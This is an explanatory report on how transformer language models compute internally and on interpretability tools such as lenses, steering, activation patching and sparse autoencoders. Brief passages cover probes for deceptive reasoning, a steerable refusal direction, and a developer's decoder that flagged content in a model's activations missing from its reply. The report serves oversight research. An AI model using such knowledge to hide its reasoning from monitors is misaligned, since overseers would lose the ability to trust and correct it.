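# How shared transformer design and training differences affect the inspectability of large language models

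## How a language model turns text into internal states

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these networks. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure, but training sets its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Interpretability is the research field that tries to work out what they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term mechanistic interpretability for work that examines a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

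Most large language models share a basic design, the transformer, introduced in 2017, so researchers can test methods developed for one model on others. But the models differ in architectural details, training and surrounding software, and these differences affect how much anyone can learn by examining their internals.

### One sentence through the network

A tokeniser, a fixed program that runs before the network, cuts text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It would probably cut "The capital of France is" into five tokens: "The", " capital", " of", " France" and " is". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models from Google (anyone can download the weights), has a vocabulary of 262 thousand entries, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*.

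The network looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, this table holds 1,410 million numbers, or about 5,400 per token, so the sentence enters that network as five vectors of that length. The rows don't depend on context, so " France" gets the same one in a text about rugby and in a text about monarchy. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), earlier transformers added a position vector at this stage, while modern ones typically use rotary embeddings, which bring in position later, inside the attention step.

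From here on the network keeps one vector per position and passes it through a stack of layers. If $x_l$ stands for the vectors that enter layer $l$, then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l).$$

The layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Nothing in it gets overwritten, although a layer can cancel earlier content by adding its negative. The function $F_l$ has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and the second works on the output of the first:

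$$F_l(x_l) = a_l + \mathrm{FFN}_l(x_l + a_l), \qquad a_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(x_l).$$

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones:

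$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad j \le i.$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to position $i$. Suppose that in one head the query at " is" closely matches the key at " France" and the weight there is 0.9. The head then adds information to " is" that comes mostly from " France". According to Zhang and colleagues, the query and key matrices determine where a head draws information from, while the value and output matrices determine what it carries over. A plot of attention weights therefore shows only where the information comes from. In 2019, researchers argued over whether such plots explain a model's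 output at all.

The feed-forward network handles each position by itself. Written neuron by neuron, it is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_j \sigma(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j.$$

Each neuron $j$ has a fixed input vector $k_j$ and a fixed output vector $v_j$ (separate from the keys and values of attention). The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear; the original transformer used one that sets negative numbers to zero. The more closely $x$ matches $k_j$, the more of $v_j$ the neuron adds to the stream. Researchers often picture this as a memory in which $k_j$ matches a pattern and $v_j$ holds the associated content. For example, a vector that already combines "capital" and "France" might activate neurons whose output vectors raise the probability of "Paris". Many current models multiply each neuron's activation by a second learned term, but the output is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors.

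These equations leave out normalisation, as do the formulas in both surveys. Before each of the two steps, the network rescales the vector, commonly by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries and multiplying each entry by a learned constant. Barez and colleagues justify the omission on the grounds that, for a fixed input, normalisation amounts to one scaling factor, and neighbouring weights can absorb the rest. But the factor depends on the whole vector, so a component that adds something very large shrinks the relative share of everything else.

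After the last layer the network normalises the vector at the final position, " is", and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. A softmax over all of them gives the probabilities:

$$z_v = u_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}(x_L), \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}},$$

where $u_v$ is the unembedding vector of token $v$ and $L$ is the number of layers. If " Paris" scored 14, " the" 11, " located" 10 and everything else far less, the probabilities would be roughly 94, 5 and 2 per cent. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one.

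Because every layer only adds, the final vector has an exact breakdown:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} F_l(x_l).$$

With the normalisation factor held fixed, the logit for " Paris" splits in the same way, into one contribution from the embedding and one from each attention head and feed-forward network. Many interpretability tools rely on this, including "lenses", which decode an intermediate vector as if it were the final one. However, the sum does not show how later contributions depend on earlier ones. The contribution of a head in layer 30 depends partly on what layer 12 added to the stream, so deleting the layer 12 term would change many later terms as well.

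### What one position's vector can contain

Halfway through the layers, the vector at " is" is the token's embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. It can carry the token's identity, its grammatical role, the country that attention copied from the word before, and a partial guess at the next word. It can also carry information that has no use at this position, because later positions will draw on this vector through attention and training adjusts the weights to improve predictions there too.

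The restriction $j \le i$ means that the vector at " France" cannot depend on later tokens, so it is the same whether the text continues with " is" or " fell".

Even for this five-token sentence, a 60-layer model with 5,400 numbers per vector would compute about 1.6 million numbers in the residual stream, not counting neurons or attention weights. The individual numbers in the stream mean little, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and get the same output. Researchers therefore look for meaning in the stream along directions, which can be any combination of its coordinates. Neurons in the feed-forward network are more natural units, because $\sigma$ acts on each one separately, so their space cannot be freely rotated in this way.

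There may be far more meaningful directions than coordinates. A space of 5,400 dimensions has room for only 5,400 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to store many more properties than they have dimensions, with some interference between the properties. The main observation in favour of the hypothesis is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues treat it as unproven, and cite theoretical work in which such mixed neurons arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

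### Recorded, decoded, causal

Inspectability is the degree to which people can get at a model's internal states and learn from them why it behaves as it does. It breaks down into three questions:

1. Can someone record the state, for instance the vector at " France" after layer 20?
2. Can someone decode it, meaning recover a stated property from it, reliably and on inputs that played no part in building the decoder?
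3. Does the decoded content cause behaviour, so that changing it in the state changes the output in the way one would predict?

The first depends on access. Anyone with the weights can record all of the model's internal states, but someone who sees only the text of its replies can't record any of them. The other two are unsolved even for the developer, and research on them often uses three concepts.

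Activations are the numbers a model computes on a particular input. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's computation that the activations represent, often as a direction. In the simplest picture, a vector of activations $h$ is approximately a sum of feature directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, and the product $\phi_i \cdot h$ roughly measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. Many things that researchers call features have met only the first requirement. The survey also cites representations that lie on curves or spread over several subspaces, and it treats linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the same model may also represent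 refusal in other ways that nobody has found.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. To build one for "this text concerns a European country", a researcher would run a few thousand labelled texts through the model, record the vector at some layer and position, and fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the logistic function of $w \cdot h + b$ matches the labels. High accuracy on new texts shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a simple formula can extract. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, since the researcher chose the property and fitted the formula from outside. A more powerful classifier is harder to interpret, because it may be computing the property itself. Barez and colleagues therefore argue that when a probe detects deceptive reasoning, researchers need a targeted intervention to rule out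 a false positive.

Steering is one such intervention. The researcher picks a direction $v$, often the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, and replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs. If the model uses a direction for "France", subtracting it and adding one for "Italy" should move probability from " Paris" to " Rome". Success shows that the intervention can change the output, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction in normal operation, because a large $\alpha$ can take the activations well outside their usual range. The complementary test is to remove the component of $h$ along $v$ and check whether the model performs worse. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the loss, which researchers call the hydra effect.

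A state can pass the first two tests and still fail the third. One example is the vector at " France" after the last layer, when the model is predicting the word after "The capital of France is". Anyone with the weights can record this vector and decode it by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which gives the model's prediction for what follows "The capital of France". But replacing the vector with zeros at this point does not change the probability of " Paris", because the last attention step used the vectors that went into the last layer, and the unembedding for the answer uses only the vector at " is". The " France" vector contains a readable prediction because training scores the prediction at every position, but these intermediate predictions are not used when a model answers a prompt.

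A model's architecture sometimes shows whether information decoded from an activation affects the output, but usually only an experiment can, and the experiment gets harder as the decoded content gets richer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a natural language autoencoder, a tool that takes the activation at one token and produces an English description of it. A Claude-based investigator used the tool on transcripts that monitoring had flagged, looking for places where the description differed from what the model had written. In one pattern, a caveat appeared to matter in the decoded state but was missing from the reply. Staff reviewed these patterns and flagged behaviours. Such a review can catch an implausible description, but showing that the decoded caveat affected the reply requires altering the activation. The activations also all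 came from an early snapshot of the model, not the version that customers use.

### Where two models can come to differ

Two transformers with the same layout can still differ greatly inside, and the differences arise at three stages. The first is training on large collections of text and other data, which produces the base model. This is when the embeddings, attention heads and neurons first take on whatever roles they have. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text alone. Its listed sources include public web pages, partner data and text generated by the model's predecessors GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

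Post-training covers everything after pretraining: instruction tuning, safety tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic aims for an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to make its models write out long reasoning before they answer. These steps typically adjust the same matrices without changing the layout. A probe fitted to the base model will therefore still run on the assistant, but its direction may no longer mean the same thing.

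The third source is the deployment wrapper, which lies outside the weights and includes the system prompt, chat format, serving software, filters and interface. The system prompt's tokens come before the conversation, so they can alter the activations at every later position through attention. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, with no change to the weights.

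Filters can also change which model answers a query. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. The same is true of their successors, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents as one underlying model. When Fable's safeguards flag a query about cybersecurity or biology, the system often passes it to a less capable model. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, flagged cybersecurity requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 5. An outsider who compared Fable and Mythos on such questions could easily infer an internal difference between them because some of the answers came from a third model.

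### What developers disclose about closed models

Developers have partly disclosed whether the leading closed models follow the design described above. Google, the most open of the three big American developers, describes its Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parameters. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes that model the same way. Neither description covers Gemini 4, the current generation.

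Google publishes far more detail about its open-weight Gemma models than about Gemini. Gemma 4 models are decoder-only transformers, the type this section has described, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Images and audio can enter the same stream as text. In the 12-billion-parameter version, according to Google's *Gemma 4 31B* model page, simple linear layers project image patches and raw audio directly into the embedding space, and one transformer processes everything from there. It is reasonable to expect Gemini to resemble Gemma, but nobody outside Google can check how closely.

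OpenAI publishes less about its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but not the model's architecture or size. The public summary of training content adds detail only about data. The company's open-weight gpt-oss models, from August 2025, are mixture-of-experts transformers, which suggests OpenAI may favor that design but doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra uses it.

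There is no official description of how Claude turns text into internal states. The training section of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers only data sources, the company's web crawler and the aims of post-training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards, found no meaningful change in that section for version 5.2 (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the earlier Claude Mythos 5, lists parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as "undisclosed".

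The case that Claude is a transformer is still strong. Barez and colleagues, one of whom lists an Anthropic affiliation, name the transformer as the architecture underlying both ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic's own inspection tools are further evidence. The natural language autoencoder works on an activation at a given token. According to the web summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the company also trained a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features) on a layer about two-thirds of the way up Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. So Claude has layers and activations tied to tokens, which fits a transformer but would also fit some hybrids that replace part of the attention with other mechanisms.

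The developers' model cards for GPT-6 Astra and the current Claude models omit the number of layers, the vector length, the type of attention and normalisation, the parameter count, and whether the networks use mixture-of-experts layers. Anthropic's researchers can record and decode Claude's states because they have this information. An outside researcher has to work on an open model and argue that the result also applies to the closed ones.

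## Reading methods that work across transformers

A researcher who studies an open model in the hope of learning about a closed one needs methods that don't depend on the details of either. Most common methods nearly meet this requirement because they rely on a few structural facts, mainly that every layer adds its output to the residual stream and that a single matrix turns the final vector into logits. Some methods only decode a state, while others change it and measure the effect on the output.

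### Splitting a logit into contributions

Direct logit attribution starts from the fact that the final vector is an exact sum of the embedding and the output of every component. To explain why a model prefers token $v$ to token $w$, a researcher records the output $c$ of each attention head and feed-forward network at the last position and computes

$$\text{share}(c) = \frac{(u_v - u_w)\cdot c}{s},$$

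where $u_v$ and $u_w$ are the unembedding vectors and $s$ is the scale by which the final normalisation divided the vector in that run. The shares add up to the gap between the two logits.

In a toy model whose residual stream has two coordinates, the embedding at the last position is (1,0), attention adds (0,2) and the feed-forward network adds (1,−1), giving a final vector of (2,1). The unembedding vectors are (1,1) for Paris and (1,−1) for Rome. Without normalisation, Paris scores 3 and Rome scores 1. The difference between the two unembedding vectors is (0,2), and taking its dot product with each component splits Paris's lead of 2 into 0 from the embedding, +4 from attention and −2 from the feed-forward network.

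Restoring the normalisation divides (2,1) by its root mean square, $\sqrt{(4+1)/2} \approx 1.581$, so the gap shrinks to 1.265. If that scale is held fixed, every share shrinks by the same factor and the shares still add up to the gap. But the scale depends on all three components, so removing one from the final vector may change the gap by an amount other than its share.

| Component | Vector | Share, no normalisation | Share, scale fixed at 1.581 | Change in the gap due to the component, scale recomputed |
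|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1,0) | 0 | 0 | −0.735 |
| Attention | (0,2) | +4 | +2.530 | +2.530 |
| Feed-forward | (1,−1) | −2 | −1.265 | −1.265 |

The embedding has a share of zero because Paris and Rome score equally on it. But removing it leaves a final vector of (1,1), which lowers the scale to 1 and increases the gap from 1.265 to 2. The embedding reduced the gap only by making the vector longer. The other two rows agree only because, with these numbers, removing either component happens to leave the vector's length unchanged.

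The discrepancy can be large in a real model. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured it in GPT-2 Small, an open model with 124 million parameters. Using 1,000 text sequences, they calculated each attention head's contribution to the correct token's logit with the normalisation scale held fixed. They compared this with the change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output and normalised again. The average discrepancy was 49 per cent of the average true effect. They then fine-tuned the model while replacing the scale in each normalisation step with a constant, one step at a time, which reduced the discrepancy to zero. Across the GPT-2 family, this raised prediction loss by only 0.03 to 0.1 on a filtered test set, but the largest model became extremely overconfident on a few sequences outside that set.

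Researchers can also hold the scale fixed on purpose. Deleting a component usually shortens the vector, so normalisation amplifies everything else and partly hides the damage. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes this as a form of self-repair and freezes the scale to isolate each component's own contribution. The fixed-scale share is therefore a reasonable measure of what a component wrote towards Paris, but a poor guide to what would happen if the component were deleted.

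Either way, the method measures only direct effects, so a head that acts only through later layers gets a share close to zero, even if it is essential.

### The logit lens and its early-layer problem

The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an intermediate vector. If $h_l$ is the residual-stream vector at some position when it enters layer $l$, then

$$\text{logit lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_l)\big),$$

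where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. It needs no training and works on any model with a residual stream and an unembedding. In the toy model, Paris and Rome tie after the embedding, Paris leads by 4 after attention, and the lead falls to 2 at the end. Running the lens at every layer gives a history of the prediction like this one.

The logit lens assumes that intermediate vectors use the same coordinates as the final one, so that the direction meaning "Paris" in layer 10 still means "Paris" at the output. Training doesn't enforce this. Suppose the vector partway up is (1,−1), and a later layer reads the second coordinate and adds −2 times its value to it. The final vector is then (1,1) and the model answers Paris, but the lens applied to the earlier vector gives Rome a score of 2 and Paris 0. The lens favors the wrong answer by a clear margin even though the network is working correctly.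 It is usually reliable close to the output, where few layers remain to make such changes, and less so in early layers, where nearly all of the computation is still to come.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) called the logit lens brittle in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises their findings: the vectors' statistics differ more the more layers separate them, the readings favour certain tokens whatever the input, and the lens fails altogether on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Both are ordinary transformers, so the lens isn't guaranteed to work on a model just because it has the right layout.

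### A learned correction

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, puts a learned map in front of the output step:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big).$$

Belrose and colleagues keep the model frozen and train a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$ for each layer, so that the decoded distribution matches the model's final distribution as closely as possible. In the toy example, $A_l$ could learn to flip the sign of the second coordinate, and the lens would then correctly give Paris. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, they found the tuned lens more predictive and less biased than the logit lens.

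The tuned lens has a weakness because its map is trained to match the model's final answer, even at layers where the model may not have reached that answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a question about the colour of a planet, which the model had to identify as Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the network's depth onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. The logit lens showed "Mars" in the upper layers, but below 58 per cent of the depth it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

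They also found that in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity and changed almost nothing. Nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from the constant $b_l$. Because that constant doesn't depend on the input, the advantage at those depths came mostly from matching the general statistics of text.

### The Jacobian lens

For their own method, Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, dropped the training target. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how changes at layer $l$ affect the last layer. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that records how much each coordinate of the final vector moves when one nudges each coordinate of the intermediate vector. They compute it for many prompts, source positions $t$ and later positions $t'$, and take the average:

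$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)\big).$$

In the toy example, $J_l$ is the sign flip that the logit lens omits. Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix recovers the logit lens. By the chain rule, the Jacobian through a stack of residual layers is a product of factors, each equal to the identity plus that layer's own derivative. The logit lens omits the derivatives.

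The standard J-lens uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Computing it takes one backward pass per coordinate for each sequence, though software can batch these passes. After that, each reading takes one matrix multiplication. Because the lens also counts later positions, the top tokens are those the vector would tend to make the model produce immediately or later. On the planet question, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

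Gurnee and colleagues also assembled six sets of prompts that involve a known intermediate concept found in neither the input nor the output. The J-lens recovered this concept more often than the other two methods on all six sets, though only modestly more often than the logit lens on two of them. In most layers, it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's actual next token. The researchers reasonably consider this an advantage, because a lens that shows the final answer early hides the steps before it.

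Other groups have had mixed results. On the Italian model Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that between 61 and 94 per cent of the model's depth, the J-lens detected suppressed answers on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21, a thin margin. The post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes a J-lens that did worse than the logit lens at every layer tested, whether fitted on 30 sequences or 150. This is partly unsurprising because one of the measures was the rank of the correct answer, which the J-lens isn't built to predict, but it also did worse on a task chosen to suit it. Too little data is a weak explanation, since the lens for Sonnet 4.5 outperformed competing methods with ten prompts. Model size may be a better one, as *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports a successful replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a much larger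 open model.

#### What the average leaves out

An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length one,

$$\lVert J_l v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the response at the last layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the responses agree across later token positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). If a nudge pushes the output one way in half the contexts and the opposite way in the rest, the responses cancel and the lens shows nothing, however large each one was. The lens therefore shows concepts with a steady effect, such as the topic of a document, more strongly than those whose role changes with every sentence.

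A test on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fits this account. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found that the J-lens ranks a country's name first or second at the country's own token from layer 1 onwards, but ranks many ordinary words in the hundreds or worse until about halfway through the layers. Words with more dictionary senses ranked lower. "Flat" has 24 senses in the database they used, and until context shows which one is meant, there is no consistent effect for an average to capture.

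The vocabulary also limits what the J-lens can show, because every reading is a list of single tokens. "Prompt injection" can appear only as "prompt" and "injection", and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) is one attempt to extend the lens to longer phrases.

#### Refinements during 2026

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens output is mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what they hold. The post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives good evidence that the lens fails to read them. The R-lens computes the same average as the J-lens, but with a modified backward pass that treats the normalisation scale and the nonlinear part of the activation function as constants, and splits credit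 evenly where two terms multiply. The model's forward computation is unchanged. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens gives "Japan" at the token "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens does so only from layer 14. Deleting R-lens directions also reduced accuracy more than deleting J-lens directions in most of the tested models, so the early readings aren't just noise. The smallest models showed no gain from the R-lens.

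Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built on this with the J++ lens. Because some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives, Ayonrinde and Lindsey sort the activations at each layer into clusters, fit a Jacobian to each cluster and learn weights for combining the Jacobians. In practice, the weights mostly discard bad clusters. The J++ lens still has one matrix per layer, and in their tests it recovered intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

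### Editing what a lens reads

A decoded word is a hypothesis about what the model uses. To test it, one can change the part of the vector that reads as that word and let the remaining layers run. Each token has a lens direction, which is $u_v$ for the logit lens and $J_l^\top u_v$ for the J-lens. If $\hat d_o$ and $\hat d_n$ are the directions for an old and a new word, scaled to length one, then $c = h\cdot \hat d_o$ is the vector's component along the old word. Zahedi and colleagues take that component out and put a multiple of its size along the new word:

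$$h_{\text{new}} = (h - c\,\hat d_o) + s\,|c|\,\hat d_n,$$

where $s$ sets the strength. Gurnee and colleagues use a close relative that exchanges the vector's coordinates along the two directions. Both leave the rest of the vector alone.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues tried such swaps on 50 similar two-step questions. The answer matched the swapped-in concept in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

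The "spider" direction might already contain a bit of "8", so that swapping it would edit the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent, so the model seems to have used "spider" before it had computed "8".

A word that is readable with the lens can affect the model's output on one task but not on another. In another experiment, the model was given a passage in Spanish and one of four tasks: name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the text, or check whether the language changed partway through. "Spanish" was readable at similar rates in all four. After a swap to "French", the model named French as the language, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to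 Victor Hugo. But it still continued the text in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The test used only eight passages, but the contrast between tasks was nearly total. The lens output alone would not have shown which tasks depended on the word.

Token position also affects whether the model uses a word that researchers can read from it. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B for the capital of the state containing Dallas and could read "Texas" both at "Dallas" and at the last token. Across a larger set of such questions, swaps at the city token could redirect the answer 92 to 98 per cent of the time, but the model did not use the word at all at the last token.

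Their comparison of edit directions only partly fits the survey literature, in which Barez and colleagues regard the logit lens as mainly a decoding tool, with little use for interventions. That view looks right for edits meant to change what the model reasons from. In lookups of capitals and of the companies behind products, J-lens swaps at the best layer succeeded in 73 and 45 per cent of pairs, compared with 2 and 16 per cent for logit lens swaps at the same layers and at most 1 per cent for random edits of equal size. But the logit lens direction was much better at making the model output a chosen word. Added to the last token's vector, it worked for at least 90 per cent of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards, while the J-lens direction did not reach that rate until layers 22 to 30. The two directions for a word are nearly perpendicular in the middle of the network. The logit lens direction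 represents the word as the output step will score it, while the J-lens direction represents whatever later layers tend to turn into that word.

A failed swap is weak evidence that a vector lacks the information or that the model doesn't use it. On antonym and translation tasks, swaps along either lens's directions worked in at most 7 per cent of cases. But copying in the whole vector from a prompt that contained the new word worked 80 to 88 per cent of the time, so the vector held the information and the model used it.

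### Activation patching

Copying whole states in this way is activation patching, and it requires no theory of what the state means. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, say "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", runs both and stores the activations. The Italy prompt then runs again, with one activation $a$ replaced by its value from the France run. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) gives the effect as

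$$\text{effect}(a) = M\big(\text{Italy run with } a \leftarrow a_{\text{France}}\big) - M\big(\text{Italy run}\big),$$

where $M$ is a number computed from the output, often the logit of " Paris" minus the logit of " Rome". A large effect means that this activation carries information the model uses to tell the two prompts apart.

Patching can show where information moves. In a prompt about Russia, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the vector for Russia with the one for Japan from a matching prompt, one layer at a time. Patching any layer up to 21 changed the answer to Tokyo. From layer 22 on, the answer stayed Moscow because later tokens had already received the relevant information from the Russia token.

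Each measurement needs its own run of the network. For a five-token prompt and a 60-layer model, patching every position after every layer takes 300 runs, and patching single heads takes more. The choice of the second prompt also determines what the experiment measures. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, one set of patches used prompts with a different correct letter and another used prompts with different answer content. These sets isolate different steps of the task.

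A transplanted activation, like a large steering vector, may put the network into a state that no real text would produce. *reward-lens* (2026) warns, citing earlier work, that a non-trivial share of large patching effects are spurious for this reason. The software it describes flags any patched activation that lies too far from those seen in normal runs.

A good control can be more convincing than a threshold. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, in Gemma 3, edits at two neighbouring positions pushed activations about equally far from their normal range but had markedly different effects on the model's stated confidence. General disruption can't explain that difference.

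A subtler problem is that researchers usually patch one place at a time and then combine the results into a story about several. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show what this can miss. Let head A feed head B, and summarise their outputs by the numbers $a$ and $b$. Suppose that B's output follows A's along a straight line, $b = ma + k$, and that $a_0$ is A's normal value. Now consider a term in the model's behaviour of the form

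$$g(a,b) = (a - a_0)(b - ma - k).$$

Patching B leaves A at $a_0$, so the first bracket is zero. Patching A makes B recompute its value, which then falls on the line, so the second bracket is zero. No single-site experiment can therefore detect $g$, although $g$ may have a large effect when both heads change.

With two sites, polynomials of degree three or less form a 10-dimensional space. Single-site patching constrains 7 of those dimensions and misses 30 per cent. With five sites, it constrains 16 of 56 dimensions and misses 71 per cent. The result also depends on how the sites are connected. Patching can miss only terms of degree five or more through normalisation, and it can't miss any through a softmax.

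In 185 runs on three trained models, GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues found that single-site patching never completely missed a term of degree three or less. But in 171 of the runs, patching both sites together made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible, in mean square. They then tested one connection in a GPT-2 circuit that identifies the recipient in sentences like "John gave a drink to". Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.6 per cent in the median run. The usual shortcut was safe in this test, but the test covered only one connection in a small model, and they treat the result as exploratory.

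### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Lenses can name only what the vocabulary names, and patching moves whole vectors without saying what is in them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find the parts, by rewriting an activation vector $h$ with a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

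ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

so the SAE has to reproduce $h$ while paying for every feature it switches on. Many newer versions simply keep the $k$ strongest features. For a stream of 5,400 dimensions the dictionary might hold 100,000 directions, with perhaps a hundred active at a token. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most and give it a label, which is a separate step with its own errors.

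An SAE depends little on the architecture, since it can be trained on any layer that outputs vectors of a fixed length. It assumes that activations are close to sparse sums of fixed directions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. Some researchers argue that individual neurons would work nearly as well as these directions. Each layer of each model needs its own SAE, though crosscoders extend the method by learning one dictionary for several layers or models.

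Barez and colleagues list several measures of quality. One is loss recovery: replace $h$ with $\hat h$ during a run, and compare the model's prediction loss with its normal loss and with the loss after wiping the activation out:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstructed}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}}.$$

With invented but plausible losses of 2.0 normally, 10.0 after wiping and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the score is 0.95. This overstates how good the SAE is because the score compares it with wiping, which is far more damaging. In a language model, a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.4 would be a serious drop in ability.

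Squared error may also be a poor guide to which parts of a vector affect the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a part built from J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it put the swapped-in item among the model's five most likely outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder. An SAE could therefore reproduce nine-tenths of the variance and still get the part that influences the output wrong, so its features need the same causal tests as lens readings. Barez and colleagues recommend deleting the feature, comparing the damage with that from deleting random components of matched size, and checking that unrelated behaviour survives. They also recommend training with several random seeds, since different seeds can produce different dictionaries.

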